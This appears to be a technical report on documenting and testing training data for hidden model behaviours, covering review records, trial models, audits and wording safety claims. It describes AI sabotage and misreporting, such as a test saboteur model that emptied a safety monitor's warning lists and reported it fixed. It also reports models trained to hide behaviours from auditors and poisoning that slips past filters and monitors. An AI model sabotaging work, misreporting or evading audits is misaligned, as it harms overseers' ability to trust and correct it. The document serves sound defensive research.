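A reader can now calculate how much a clean review lowers the estimated risk. The false-alarm rate in the test was 5%, so the likelihood ratio for implied content is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. A clean review therefore lowers a small starting risk by only about a quarter. For statistical traces the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so a clean review does not change the estimate. The reviewers missed none of the 20 conventional backdoors, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 14% on their miss rate. Assuming a 5% false-alarm rate, the ratio for conventional backdoors is at most about 0.15.

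The record also shows how uncertain these figures are. With 6 detections in 20 trials, the true detection rate for implied content could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. An inductive backdoor would be a form of implied content, so the developer would benefit most from planting more datasets that contain it.

This record is less flattering than the vague statement but much more useful. It shows, for instance, that the review can't detect statistical traces and that a language model drafted 8,800 of the dialogues, so the reader knows to ask for that model's history.

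### What existing schemes ask for

Developers already fill in several kinds of data documentation, but these may not be enough to serve as the review record. They mostly cover where the data came from and what it contains, with much less on how well anyone checked it or what it does to a model.

AMLAS has one of the most detailed procedures. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* web page reports that organisations from healthcare to transport have used it. In the data-management stage, one of six, developers specify in advance how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. They log their decisions as they collect and process the data, compare the result with the specification, and justify every discrepancy.

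A review record should identify both a fault in the data and its remedy. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that has to recognise British road signs but whose training images come from Germany. The developers have to search for signs that don't exist in Britain and remove those images.

The check for completeness could expose an inductive backdoor. In the New Zealand recipes, a count by month would show that December was missing. But somebody has to choose what to count, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The 2021 guidance gives an example with 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Customer-service dialogues vary in far more ways than road signs do, too many for anyone to list.

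York designed AMLAS mainly for components such as image classifiers, and Paterson and colleagues note that large language models are not their primary concern. The 2021 guidance also states that data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, and it addresses the model's behaviour in later stages.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a questionnaire modelled on the data sheets for electronic components. They ask who created the dataset and why, how the creators sampled and processed the data, whether they kept the raw data, and what errors the dataset contains. The answers cover much of what an outsider needs to know about origin and content. But Gebru and colleagues don't intend datasheets to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains, so an outsider has only the creator's word for the answers. Their closest question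 to behavioural effect is whether anything about the data might affect its future uses.

Appel found that neither datasheets nor model cards, a similar format for describing models, have a section on security. She would add questions to datasheets about the risk of attack, countermeasures, known attacks and security updates. One of her questions is "Were mitigations against adversarial attacks conducted?", and a developer with a very weak filter could truthfully answer yes. Gebru and colleagues had reworded their own questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. It would be better to ask what share of planted attacks the countermeasures caught.

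ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification for AI in road vehicles, sets out a separate life cycle for datasets, including requirements, safety analysis, verification and maintenance. A more general international standard, ISO/IEC 5259-3, sets requirements for managing data quality. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence data quality for analytics and machine learning*, the standard doesn't define a detailed process, methods or metrics. A company could therefore meet it without using any particular measure of how well its reviewers detect hidden behaviours.

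Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires providers to manage the origin, collection and preparation of their data, and to examine it for harmful biases and gaps. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The 40,000 dialogues could meet all these requirements and still contain an inductive backdoor. Article 15 calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

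Developers of general-purpose models have different duties under the Act. They must publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in 2025. The template groups data by source, such as public datasets, web pages, user data and text from other models. The contractor's dialogues might appear in the summary only within a general description of privately obtained data.

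The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, also from 2025, goes further. Its documentation form covers how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data and looked for unsuitable sources. For the most capable models, the code also requires evaluations of the finished model's behaviour, but these don't trace a behaviour to a particular dataset.

| Scheme | Origin | Content | Behavioural effect |
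|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS, data-management stage | Yes, in the log of decisions | Yes, against requirements set in advance | No, later stages test the model |
| Datasheets for datasets | Yes, on the creator's word | Yes | Barely, through a question about future uses |
| ISO/PAS 8800, data provisions | Partly | Yes | Mainly through separate tests of the AI system |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Yes | Yes, with an emphasis on bias and gaps | Only indirectly, through possible biases |
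| EU training-content summary | Yes, in broad categories | In outline | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, including how the developer cleaned the data | Yes, for the most capable models, but not dataset by dataset |

A developer can reuse its answers from these schemes for the entries on coverage, sampling and processing. It will usually need to add what the reviewers knew, which hidden behaviours they considered and how many planted datasets they caught. Datasheets, the data stage of AMLAS and Article 10 do not call for a detection rate.

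People also tend to skip the awkward parts of a form. Appel cites a study of model cards in which fewer than half the models had a card. Developers filled in the training section most often, but fewer than 20% of cards had anything under risks and limitations. Gebru and colleagues noticed that product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so they moved these questions to the relevant stages of the work. The same approach suits a review record, where requiring the number of missed datasets beside the number caught makes it hard for a developer to report only one.

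### Publishing the record without helping attackers

Appel raises the objection to her own proposal that detailed security documentation might help attackers, especially if it is public. For example, an attacker who read the record for the 40,000 dialogues would know that the judge had to flag 2% of a dataset, and could test drafts until it flagged only 1.5%. The list of 12 behaviours would be just as useful, because it shows what to avoid.

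This is a good reason to withhold some entries from the public, but not from everyone. METR read the passages that Anthropic withheld from its public sabotage report. Lee and colleagues envisage a more formal arrangement in which government bodies or accredited third parties check a safety case and verify that its evidence is authentic. The EU code works partly this way. Authorities can request the documentation form, and companies that build on the model receive some of the information, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

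For the dialogues, the developer could publish how much data it reviewed, how it drew the samples, who the reviewers were and what they caught in the blind test. It could share the judge's instructions, the 2% cut-off, the list of behaviours and the planted datasets only with trusted reviewers. If it also published a hash of the full record, the trusted reviewers could confirm that the record hadn't changed since then.

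The detection rates are the hardest part of the record to decide whether to publish. If the record shows that reviewers caught only 1 of 20 datasets with statistical traces, an attacker can see which method to use, but published research already shows that reviewers struggle with such data. Without the rates, public readers can't weigh the review. If a developer still prefers to keep them private, the outside reviewer should publish a conclusion for each kind of backdoor, such as "weak evidence against implied content". A single verdict of "adequate" would be as vague as the developer's original statement.

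Restricted access also has drawbacks. Anyone who receives the full record could leak it, and the public has to trust a reviewer whom the developer may have chosen and paid. The published part should therefore name the reviewer, describe what they saw and didn't see, and disclose whether the developer could veto their conclusions. It should also state whether the measured detection rates would hold if an attacker obtained the restricted part.

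## Testing what the data does to a model

The record for the 40,000 dialogues shows who checked the data and how well, but not how a model will behave after training on it. The developer has to train a model on the dialogues and test it to find out, using either a trial model before the main run or the finished model afterwards. If a trial goes badly, the developer can still drop the dataset.

### Trial models and matched controls

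In a trial, the developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on the dataset and another copy, the control, on different data. Testers then ask both copies the same questions. If the copies differ only in their fine-tuning data, any consistent difference in their answers comes from that data.

The control should be a model fine-tuned with the same settings on a similar amount of data with the same format and subject. The starting model isn't a sufficient control, because almost any fine-tuning changes a model's style and the length of its answers. Draganov and colleagues provide a good example of control data with the clean version of their *Phantom Transfer* dataset. Both versions teach a model to answer briefly, so if only the poisoned one makes it favour Ronald Reagan, brevity isn't the cause.

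A developer can't remove a bias it doesn't know about, so it has to compare different parts of its own data. After engineers removed duplicates, 38,800 dialogues remained. A language model had drafted 8,800 of them, and the contractor's staff had written the other 30,000. The developer could train one copy of the model on the drafted dialogues and another on 8,800 of the staff's. A trait that came from the drafting model should appear in only the first copy. Both trials should use LoRA at rank 16 and include the 150,000 older dialogues, as the real run will, because Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depended on such details.

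A control can also hide a problem if it has the same one. Suppose a developer compares a model trained on the New Zealand recipes with a copy trained on a second New Zealand publisher's recipes, which also include none for December. Both copies will suggest cherries, so the comparison will show no difference. Testers should therefore put the same questions to the starting model, which suggested root vegetables and would reveal the change. Comparison with the starting model shows whether fine-tuning changed anything, and the matched control helps to show whether this dataset was responsible.

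### Questions outside the data's subject

Customer-service questions would show whether the training worked, but unwanted behaviour may appear only in response to other questions, so most of the test questions should have little to do with the data. Testers could ask the model for opinions, medical advice, computer code and help with requests it should refuse, in several languages and under several system prompts. Some questions should copy the format of the dialogues, because Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that returned only when the prompt resembled the training data. Others should cover whatever the data leaves out, such as December.

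Broad questioning can still miss a conditional behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repeat false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to mention submarines whenever the military came up. On unrelated subjects, the models showed these quirks in an average of 0.14% of answers. A language model then read samples of their output without being told what to look for. Its guesses about the quirks were rarely close, except with one group of submarine models.

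### Comparing internal activity

Testers can also compare two models' activations, the numbers each model computes internally while processing text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at the first five tokens, averaged the results, and translated the average difference into the words it most resembled. They also magnified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered neutral questions.

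One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, a case of subliminal learning. The words closest to its average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers magnified the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about cat coffee. The study tested only one model with subliminal learning, but the result is an encouraging sign that this method can detect the effects of statistical traces that reviewers can't find by reading the data.

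The study covered 33 fine-tuned models. An agent based on GPT-5 received these clues and could question each model five times. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models and gave a largely correct description of the details for 30%. An agent that had no clues but could ask 50 questions reached 39% and 1%.

The clues grew weaker when the training data was less uniform. After Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for recognising the topic. Broad training, the kind that turns a model into an assistant, left weak clues or none. The researchers suspect the clues come from overfitting to a theme that all the training examples share.

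A developer could therefore run an extra trial on the new dialogues alone. This would test behaviour less realistically, but any trace in the activations should be easier to read. The method would still have trouble with the recipes. Their common theme is food, so food words would probably come up first, and the developer would learn nothing new from them.

Szablewski and colleagues found that success in finding a quirk also depends on how the model acquired it. They trained each quirk into models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Four techniques for reading the models' internals still gave very different results depending on the training method. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made no difference in the other four, so the fading that Minder and colleagues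 saw isn't a general rule.

Quirks were hardest to find when a model had learned them from another model's output. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified 41.1% of quirks that came from direct training but only 16.3% of those learned from a quirky teacher model's output. Testing the trained model is therefore a weaker check on a dataset that another model wrote.

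The best results generally required a reference model for comparison. A developer running its own trial can use the starting model, which it keeps, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished model has no reference model.

### Describing a dataset before training

Interpretability can also help a developer predict what a dataset will teach before training on it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, developed a method for preference data, where each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They ran a model over the answers and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and measured how much more strongly each group appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones. If *u* is that difference for one example, the score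 for a concept in one part of the dataset is

Δ = (average *u* inside that part) − (average *u* in the rest).

In an invented example, the preferred answers to refund requests blame the customer 12 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. In the rest of the data the gap is 2 points, so Δ is 10 points, and training would probably teach the model to blame customers who want refunds. The subtraction is needed because preferred answers may be longer and so show more of nearly every concept. In one version of the method, the researchers also discarded any effect that changed sign between two halves of the data.

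They tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how the model changed when examples were grouped by the topic of the answers, and 58% when examples were grouped by kind of prompt. They attribute the drop partly to rarity, since a group of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The method revealed problems in Dolci. In parts of the dataset, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, and the model scored lower on a safety test after training. The model also became more sycophantic about speculative physics and more likely to add links to answers on sensitive topics. A reviewer who checked the preferred answers for bad content could have caught the unsafe ones, but would probably have approved the ones with added links.

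The method's predictions were weaker for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, and a backdoor is such a change. A strict inductive backdoor is even harder to predict, because the data contains neither the prompts that trigger it nor the answers the method would need to measure. None of the recipes is for December, so the method can't score what the model will suggest for that month. It might still identify southern-hemisphere seasons as a prominent concept, which would give testers a good reason to ask about December. If the data has only one answer per prompt, the developer would also have to supply a second answer for comparison, perhaps from the starting model.

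A developer worried about particular traits can look for each one directly. Bhalla and colleagues did this for traits such as overconfidence by subtracting a model's average activations on neutral answers from its average activations on answers that showed the trait. Researchers can use the resulting direction to detect the trait or strengthen it, and they call such directions persona vectors when the trait is one of character. Reviewers can score a dataset against a list of these vectors, but only for traits that somebody has thought of.

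Data attribution starts with a behaviour that testers have already seen and estimates which training examples contributed most to it. It could help a developer decide which examples to remove after a failed trial, but it can't help with a behaviour that nobody has noticed.

### Auditing the finished model

A trial covers one dataset, but the production model is trained on all the datasets together, so the developer still has to audit the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried several kinds of audit on models trained on *Phantom Transfer* data. Four of the models had an unconditional bias in favor of Reagan, and four others had a bias in favor of Catholicism that appeared only when the user mentioned Reagan.

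In the simplest audit, the researchers asked the model direct questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" They also prefilled answers, writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and letting the model continue. GPT-5 then judged whether something was "off". The researchers also used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the target and another scores them from 0 to 10.

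| Audit | Unconditional models | Control | Conditional models | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions: "something is off" | 100% for all four | 30% | 0–80% | 10% |
| Prefilled answers: "something is off" (two models) | 60% and 100% | 40% | 10% and 50% | 40% |
| Petri: "needs attention" score, default settings | 6.2–7.8 | 6.4 | 6.2–7.8 | 6.4 |

Direct questions worked well on the unconditional models, but they raised suspicion more often than they identified the problem. Depending on the model, GPT-5 recognised that somebody had steered the model's opinions in 0% to 60% of evaluations. It also found something wrong in 30% of evaluations of the control. An auditor would have to investigate many harmless models, often with little idea of what to look for.

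Direct questioning never identified a backdoor in the conditional models, and GPT-5's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. These models aroused suspicion in about 28% of evaluations on average, compared with 10% for the control. A clean interview therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, which would lower a small estimated risk by only about a fifth. This figure is rough because one unpoisoned Gemma-3 model served as the control for models from several families. The conditional Gemma-3 model, the closest match to that control, aroused suspicion in 80% of evaluations, while the other three conditional models did so in 0% to 20%.

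Petri barely separated the backdoored models from the control. When the researchers told it to look for backdoors, it gave the control a backdoor score of 4.8 and the backdoored models scores of 5.2, 5.0, 3.3 and 2.3. Two of the backdoored models therefore looked safer than the control.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the auditor could only chat with the model, and in 30.9% when it also had summaries of Petri's conversations. The best tool raised the success rate to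 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

Better evidence didn't always produce better guesses. Some tools found useful clues when the researchers tested them separately, but the auditor neglected the tools, couldn't tell clues from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations. A developer that tests its audit only on models trained on documents will overestimate the audit's detection rate. The benchmark also provides no false-alarm rate, because every model in it has something to find.

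### Anthropic's test with saboteurs

Anthropic cites its own audits as evidence that its models aren't trying to sabotage the company, so it tested whether the audits would catch a model that was. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were benign. The other three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but not to conceal it. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

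The sabotage was partly conditional, since it occurred mainly in work for Anthropic. Anthropic's version of Petri, run with the settings of a real audit, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

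The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two correctly, but it lost that evidence when summarising thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Any audit for rare behaviour should do the same, because a few terrible answers hardly change an average.

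The test included only three saboteurs and two benign models. By the formula for trials without a miss, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 63%, and clearing both benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which hid the saboteurs in the automated scores and made the task harder than a real audit. But the saboteurs also damaged some coding projects unrelated to Anthropic, which made the task easier by giving the auditor more to find.

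Bowman was also an informed reviewer. He knew he was looking for sabotage of Anthropic, and the automated auditor could test the model on the kind of work where the sabotage occurred. The result supports a claim that Anthropic would notice open sabotage in its own work, but offers little support for a claim about a behaviour that nobody has named. Treutlein and colleagues recommend harder tests with subtler sabotage, models that hide their aims, and models that recognise when somebody is testing them.

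### When nobody knows the trigger

Testers can find a conditional behaviour only if they supply the trigger, or something close to it, or find signs of the behaviour inside the model. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test with 3,000 random prompts has a 26% chance of including it. Testers need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. Random testing has almost no chance of finding a password of eight random letters, which has about 209 billion possible values, and the trigger may not be a word at all.

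Testers may not need the exact trigger, however. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Similarly, Draganov and colleagues found that their conditional models named Catholicism more often when the prompt mentioned the United States than when it mentioned robotics or jazz, although Reagan's name had a stronger effect. A small rise in how often a model gives an odd answer can therefore be a sign that the prompt is related to the trigger, and testers should try similar prompts before dismissing the rise as noise.

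Another approach is to get the model to reveal the trigger. A scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026 has a suspect model generate text without a prompt, since it may reproduce a trigger it memorised during training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which isn't obsessive enough to activate the behaviour.

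The paper's own detection score ranked that question second among the 512 texts. The texts ranked first and third were the number 13427 and a line of arithmetic. An investigator who recognised the question as the one meaningful result would have learned the trigger's subject, which would narrow the search a great deal, but not the trigger itself.

Memorisation is less likely to help investigators find the trigger of a strict inductive backdoor, because the trigger may never have appeared in the training data. If allowed to write freely, the recipe model would presumably produce menus for January to November. The missing December would be a clue only to an investigator who checked which months the menus covered.

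*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies how triggers work inside models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Sparse-autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, and an auditor looking for an unknown one wouldn't have known examples of triggered prompts to compare with others.

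More promisingly, activating certain features made the models write French or German without any trigger. An auditor might be able to bring out a hidden behaviour in the same way, by activating features in turn and reading the output. Nobody has yet shown that this works for an unknown behaviour in a large model, which can have a huge number of features.

Auditors also can't assume that a backdoor will form a separate part of the model that looks out of place. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that language-switching triggers relied substantially on the components that handle ordinary French and German. An inductive backdoor might be even harder to spot, since the recipe model's December menu relies on ordinary knowledge about seasons.

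*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors by exploiting internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. If this works, a developer could remove the behaviour without first finding the trigger. But without the trigger, the developer couldn't directly check that the behaviour was gone, and would have to rely on how well the method removed backdoors the developer had planted. These test backdoors would need to include inductive ones, which may not share the same mechanisms.

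### Small trial models and large production models

Trials take less computing power on a small model, but the same data can affect two models very differently. Draganov and colleagues trained three models on the same sets of 20,000 examples and measured how often each named the target:

| Model | Reagan data | Catholicism data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
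| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Models trained on clean data never named the target. Qwen was the most affected by the Reagan data and the least affected by the Catholicism data, so a developer can't pick the most sensitive model and use it for every trial. The models are similar in size, which suggests that a trial model should at least come from the same family as the production model.

Model size also affects how much a dataset changes a model. In a test with 30 public figures and Gemma-3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the data changed the larger models' preferences for a larger share of the figures. A dataset could therefore pass a trial on a small model and still change the production model. Mukherjee and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since traits spread from one field to another in similar patterns across different models. But the overall rates differed substantially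 between models, the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the training answers showed the traits openly.

A bad result from a small model is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a clean result is weaker evidence that the dataset is safe. To measure how much weaker, a developer could take 20 planted datasets that are known to change a large model and train the small one on each. If 12 of them also change the small model, the detection rate is 60%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean trial would have a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. The developer would have to isolate the large models trained on these datasets, because they would contain real backdoors.

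Testing on only part of the data can also mislead. For the *Phantom Transfer* data, 2,000 biased examples out of 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the proportion mattered more than the number. A trial on a random tenth of that data would keep the proportion and might give a fair result. But in the joint study by Anthropic and its British partners, 250 documents were enough to poison a model. A random tenth would contain about 25 of them, which might be too few to have any effect. The developer doesn't know in advance whether the proportion or the number will matter more, so the trial should use the whole dataset if possible.

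### Repeat runs and pass marks

One trial copy and one control can differ by chance, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. These differences may be small. When Szablewski and colleagues trained the cake-baking models with three different orderings, the quirk was about equally easy to read from the models' internals each time. But the researchers didn't have the resources to repeat this for the other quirks, so a developer should check how much its own runs vary.

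A simple test compares the scores of five trial copies with those of five controls. If the dataset has no effect, all 252 ways of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five are equally likely, so the chance that every trial copy scores above every control is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. With three trial copies and three controls, the chance is 1 in 20, or 5%.

The chance of a false alarm grows when testers compare many behaviours. With 50 independent behaviours, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% with five copies of each and 92% with three. Testers should therefore choose a few important behaviours in advance. They can treat any other difference as a lead and check it on newly trained copies.

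The developer should also set the pass mark before the test. It should require the test to rule out any rate higher than the safety case can tolerate. "No significant difference" is a worse pass mark because it is easier to meet when testers ask fewer questions. If the limit is 0.1%, the behaviour must not appear in any of about 3,000 relevant answers. If all those answers come from one copy, the result describes that copy and may not hold for the next training run.

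The procedure must also be able to reject a bad dataset. The developer can check this by training some copies of the model on datasets with planted behaviours and running the same tests on them under neutral names. If testers miss those copies, their approval of the real dataset means little. The developer should plant behaviours using several training methods, including training on another model's output, because the method strongly affects what auditors find. Testers also need a rule for damaged models, since a copy that gives incoherent answers shouldn't count as a pass. Mukherjee and colleagues excluded any evaluation in which at least a quarter of the answers were incoherent.

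If a serious behaviour appears in one trial copy out of five, the dataset should fail even if the average across copies is below the limit. The developer will release only one production model, and it could turn out like that copy.

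## Wording the claim and setting its limits

Suppose the developer of the customer-service assistant has finished its reviews, trials and audits, and sums them up in its safety case like this:

> The training data was reviewed and contains no backdoor.

"The training data" is too broad, because the model also learned from 150,000 older dialogues and from all the text behind its base model. "Reviewed" doesn't specify what the review could have caught. The claim that the data "contains no backdoor" wrongly treats a backdoor as part of the data, when it is a behaviour of a model. The model trained on the New Zealand recipes has a backdoor even though the recipes contain none.

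The sentence also jumps from evidence to conclusion. Feakins and colleagues criticise *Safety case template for frontier AI* for supporting one of its claims directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. The missing argument here is that a model must see bad examples to learn a bad behaviour, and inductive backdoors violate that assumption.

### A bounded version

The developer could write this instead:

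> We reviewed 38,800 dialogues from the contractor and found no sign of a hidden behaviour. In a blind test, the same procedure caught 20 of 20 datasets with conventional backdoors, 6 of 20 with implied content and 1 of 20 with statistical traces. It also flagged 3 of 60 clean datasets. We claim the dialogues are unlikely to give a model a conventional backdoor of the kinds we tested. We make no claim about inductive backdoors, or about traits from the model that drafted 8,800 of the dialogues.

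A claim that a backdoor is "unlikely" needs a number. Based on these test results, a clean review reduces the risk of a conventional backdoor to at most about 15% of its earlier value, if that risk was small to begin with.

The developer should also list the defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early account of Bloomfield and Rushby's method, compares such a list to the log of hazards that safety engineers keep. Defeaters that the developer has answered belong on the list too, because a reader may not accept the answer. For the dialogues, with some further invented details, the list might look like this:

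| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The review record, the blind test, and matching hashes for the delivered and reviewed files |
| Answered defeaters | One reader used to work for the contractor, but the other had no such link and also found nothing. Staff deleted 22 dialogues after the verdict, but only because they contained real telephone numbers. |
| Open defeaters | Harmless dialogues may together imply a harmful behaviour. The drafting model may have had a trait that nobody knows about. Nobody looked for behaviours that appear only in languages other than English. |
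| Residual doubt | The procedure missed 14 of 20 datasets with implied content and 19 of 20 with statistical traces. |
| Accepted by | The head of safety, by name, until the next model version or an event that reopens the claim |

Barrett and colleagues also include doubts about the setting a system runs in, such as system prompts that engineers added after this review.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what companies should tell regulators, recommends that developers present the strongest counterarguments to their conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out. For example, ignoring other languages may be reasonable if the assistant answers only in English, but unless the developer explains this, a reader can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

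In safety engineering, the risk owner is the person who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues describe the owner's choice as accepting the risk or spending more to reduce it. British regulation expects owners to reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By that standard, the head of safety might struggle to justify keeping the 8,800 machine-drafted dialogues if an assistant trained without them works nearly as well, because dropping them would remove an open defeater.

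The risk owner needs the authority to stop a launch. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. When the job is divided this way, the safety case should still name the person who decided, so that somebody can explain the decision later.

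### The claim in an alignment safety case

Evidence about the dialogues helps at the start of an alignment safety case, as a reason to think hidden goals were improbable before anyone tested the model.

Suppose the developer has the history described earlier, 40 comparable datasets without a harmful hidden behaviour, which leaves a risk of up to 7% per dataset. If all of that risk came from implied content, a clean review would lower it to about 5%. The developer could then write:

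> We think it unlikely that the dialogues accidentally gave the assistant a hidden goal or other harmful hidden behaviour. Our experience with 40 similar datasets is compatible with a risk of up to 7%, and the data review lowers this to about 5% for behaviours that the dialogues imply. This doesn't show that the assistant is aligned. That conclusion also depends on our trial runs and our audit of the finished model, and we would withdraw it if either found a serious problem.

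The developer can lower the limit from 7% to 5% only if the earlier datasets hadn't gone through the same review. If all 40 had passed it, 7% is already the limit for reviewed data, and lowering it would count the review twice. The claim also covers only accidents, not attacks.

If the safety case can tolerate only a 0.1% risk, the trials and the audit must bring the risk down from 5%. To do so, they must together miss fewer than about 2% of such behaviours, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to plant about 175 behaviours and find every one. The best tool in *AuditBench* led to a correct guess in only 58% of investigations. On present evidence, the developer probably can't support an alignment claim this strong, and should either weaken it or rely on safeguards as well.

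In its 2024 sketches, Anthropic described a similar situation in which developers might have circumstantial evidence or prior beliefs that a model isn't strategically deceptive but be unable to make a simple case. This problem is likely to matter more over time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* divides safety arguments into means, motive and opportunity, and predicts that arguments about motive will become the most important because very capable models may have the means and opportunity to cause harm.

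### The claim in a control safety case

A control safety case needs evidence about the dialogues only where a safeguard depends on them. Suppose the assistant can issue refunds, and a second model, the monitor, checks each refund before payment. The developer fine-tuned the monitor on the same dialogues to teach it what ordinary customer service looks like. The claim could read:

> We assume that the assistant may try to issue fraudulent refunds. In tests, the monitor blocked 95 of 100 planted frauds and 2% of honest refunds. The data review is evidence that the monitor has no conventional backdoor. But both models were trained on the same dialogues, so one phrase might make the assistant issue fraudulent refunds and the monitor approve them. If that happened, the payment system, which contains no language model, would still limit refunds to £5,000 a day.

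The data evidence supports trust in one component, and the last sentence states what follows if that trust is misplaced. The developer should work out that consequence in full. If accountants compare refunds with returned goods once a week, the loss could reach £35,000 before anyone notices. The limit also does not stop the assistant from revealing customers' details, which requires a separate safeguard.

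*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends assessing the trustworthiness of any AI model that carries out part of the controls. It also says that arguments about opportunity are strongest when developers regularly test them against an adversary. OpenAI tests its containment this way, using teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents that should be isolated from them. The assistant's developer could run a smaller test by planting the same trigger in copies of the assistant and the monitor, then checking whether the daily limit holds.

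### When evidence adds up

Both versions of the claim combine several kinds of evidence, and the combination is strong only if the methods fail in different cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10%, the same as for one safeguard, if they always fail together.

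Filters can share a blind spot even when they work in different ways. Besides counting words and using model judges, Draganov and colleagues tried four filters that convert each prompt and answer into a list of numbers and look for suspicious patterns. After each filter had cleaned the data, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers. A developer could report that the data passed all these filters and have little more evidence than after the first.

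Unrelated methods can also miss the same backdoor for different reasons. Reviewers missed the conditional preference for Catholicism because they couldn't see it in the text, and auditors mostly missed it because they didn't mention Reagan. Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers need to combine provenance, audits of whole datasets and audits of the trained model. This is sensible, but all three could still fail to catch a behaviour whose trigger is unknown.

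How much confidence combined evidence gives also depends on what each piece supports. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes "alternative" arguments, where each piece of evidence supports the same claim on its own, from "complementary" arguments, where each piece covers only part of the claim. A trial run and an audit are partly alternatives, because either might reveal a hidden behaviour. Custody and a content review are complementary, so perfect custody doesn't make up for a review that misses implied content. The developer therefore can't treat them as two chances to catch the same problem.

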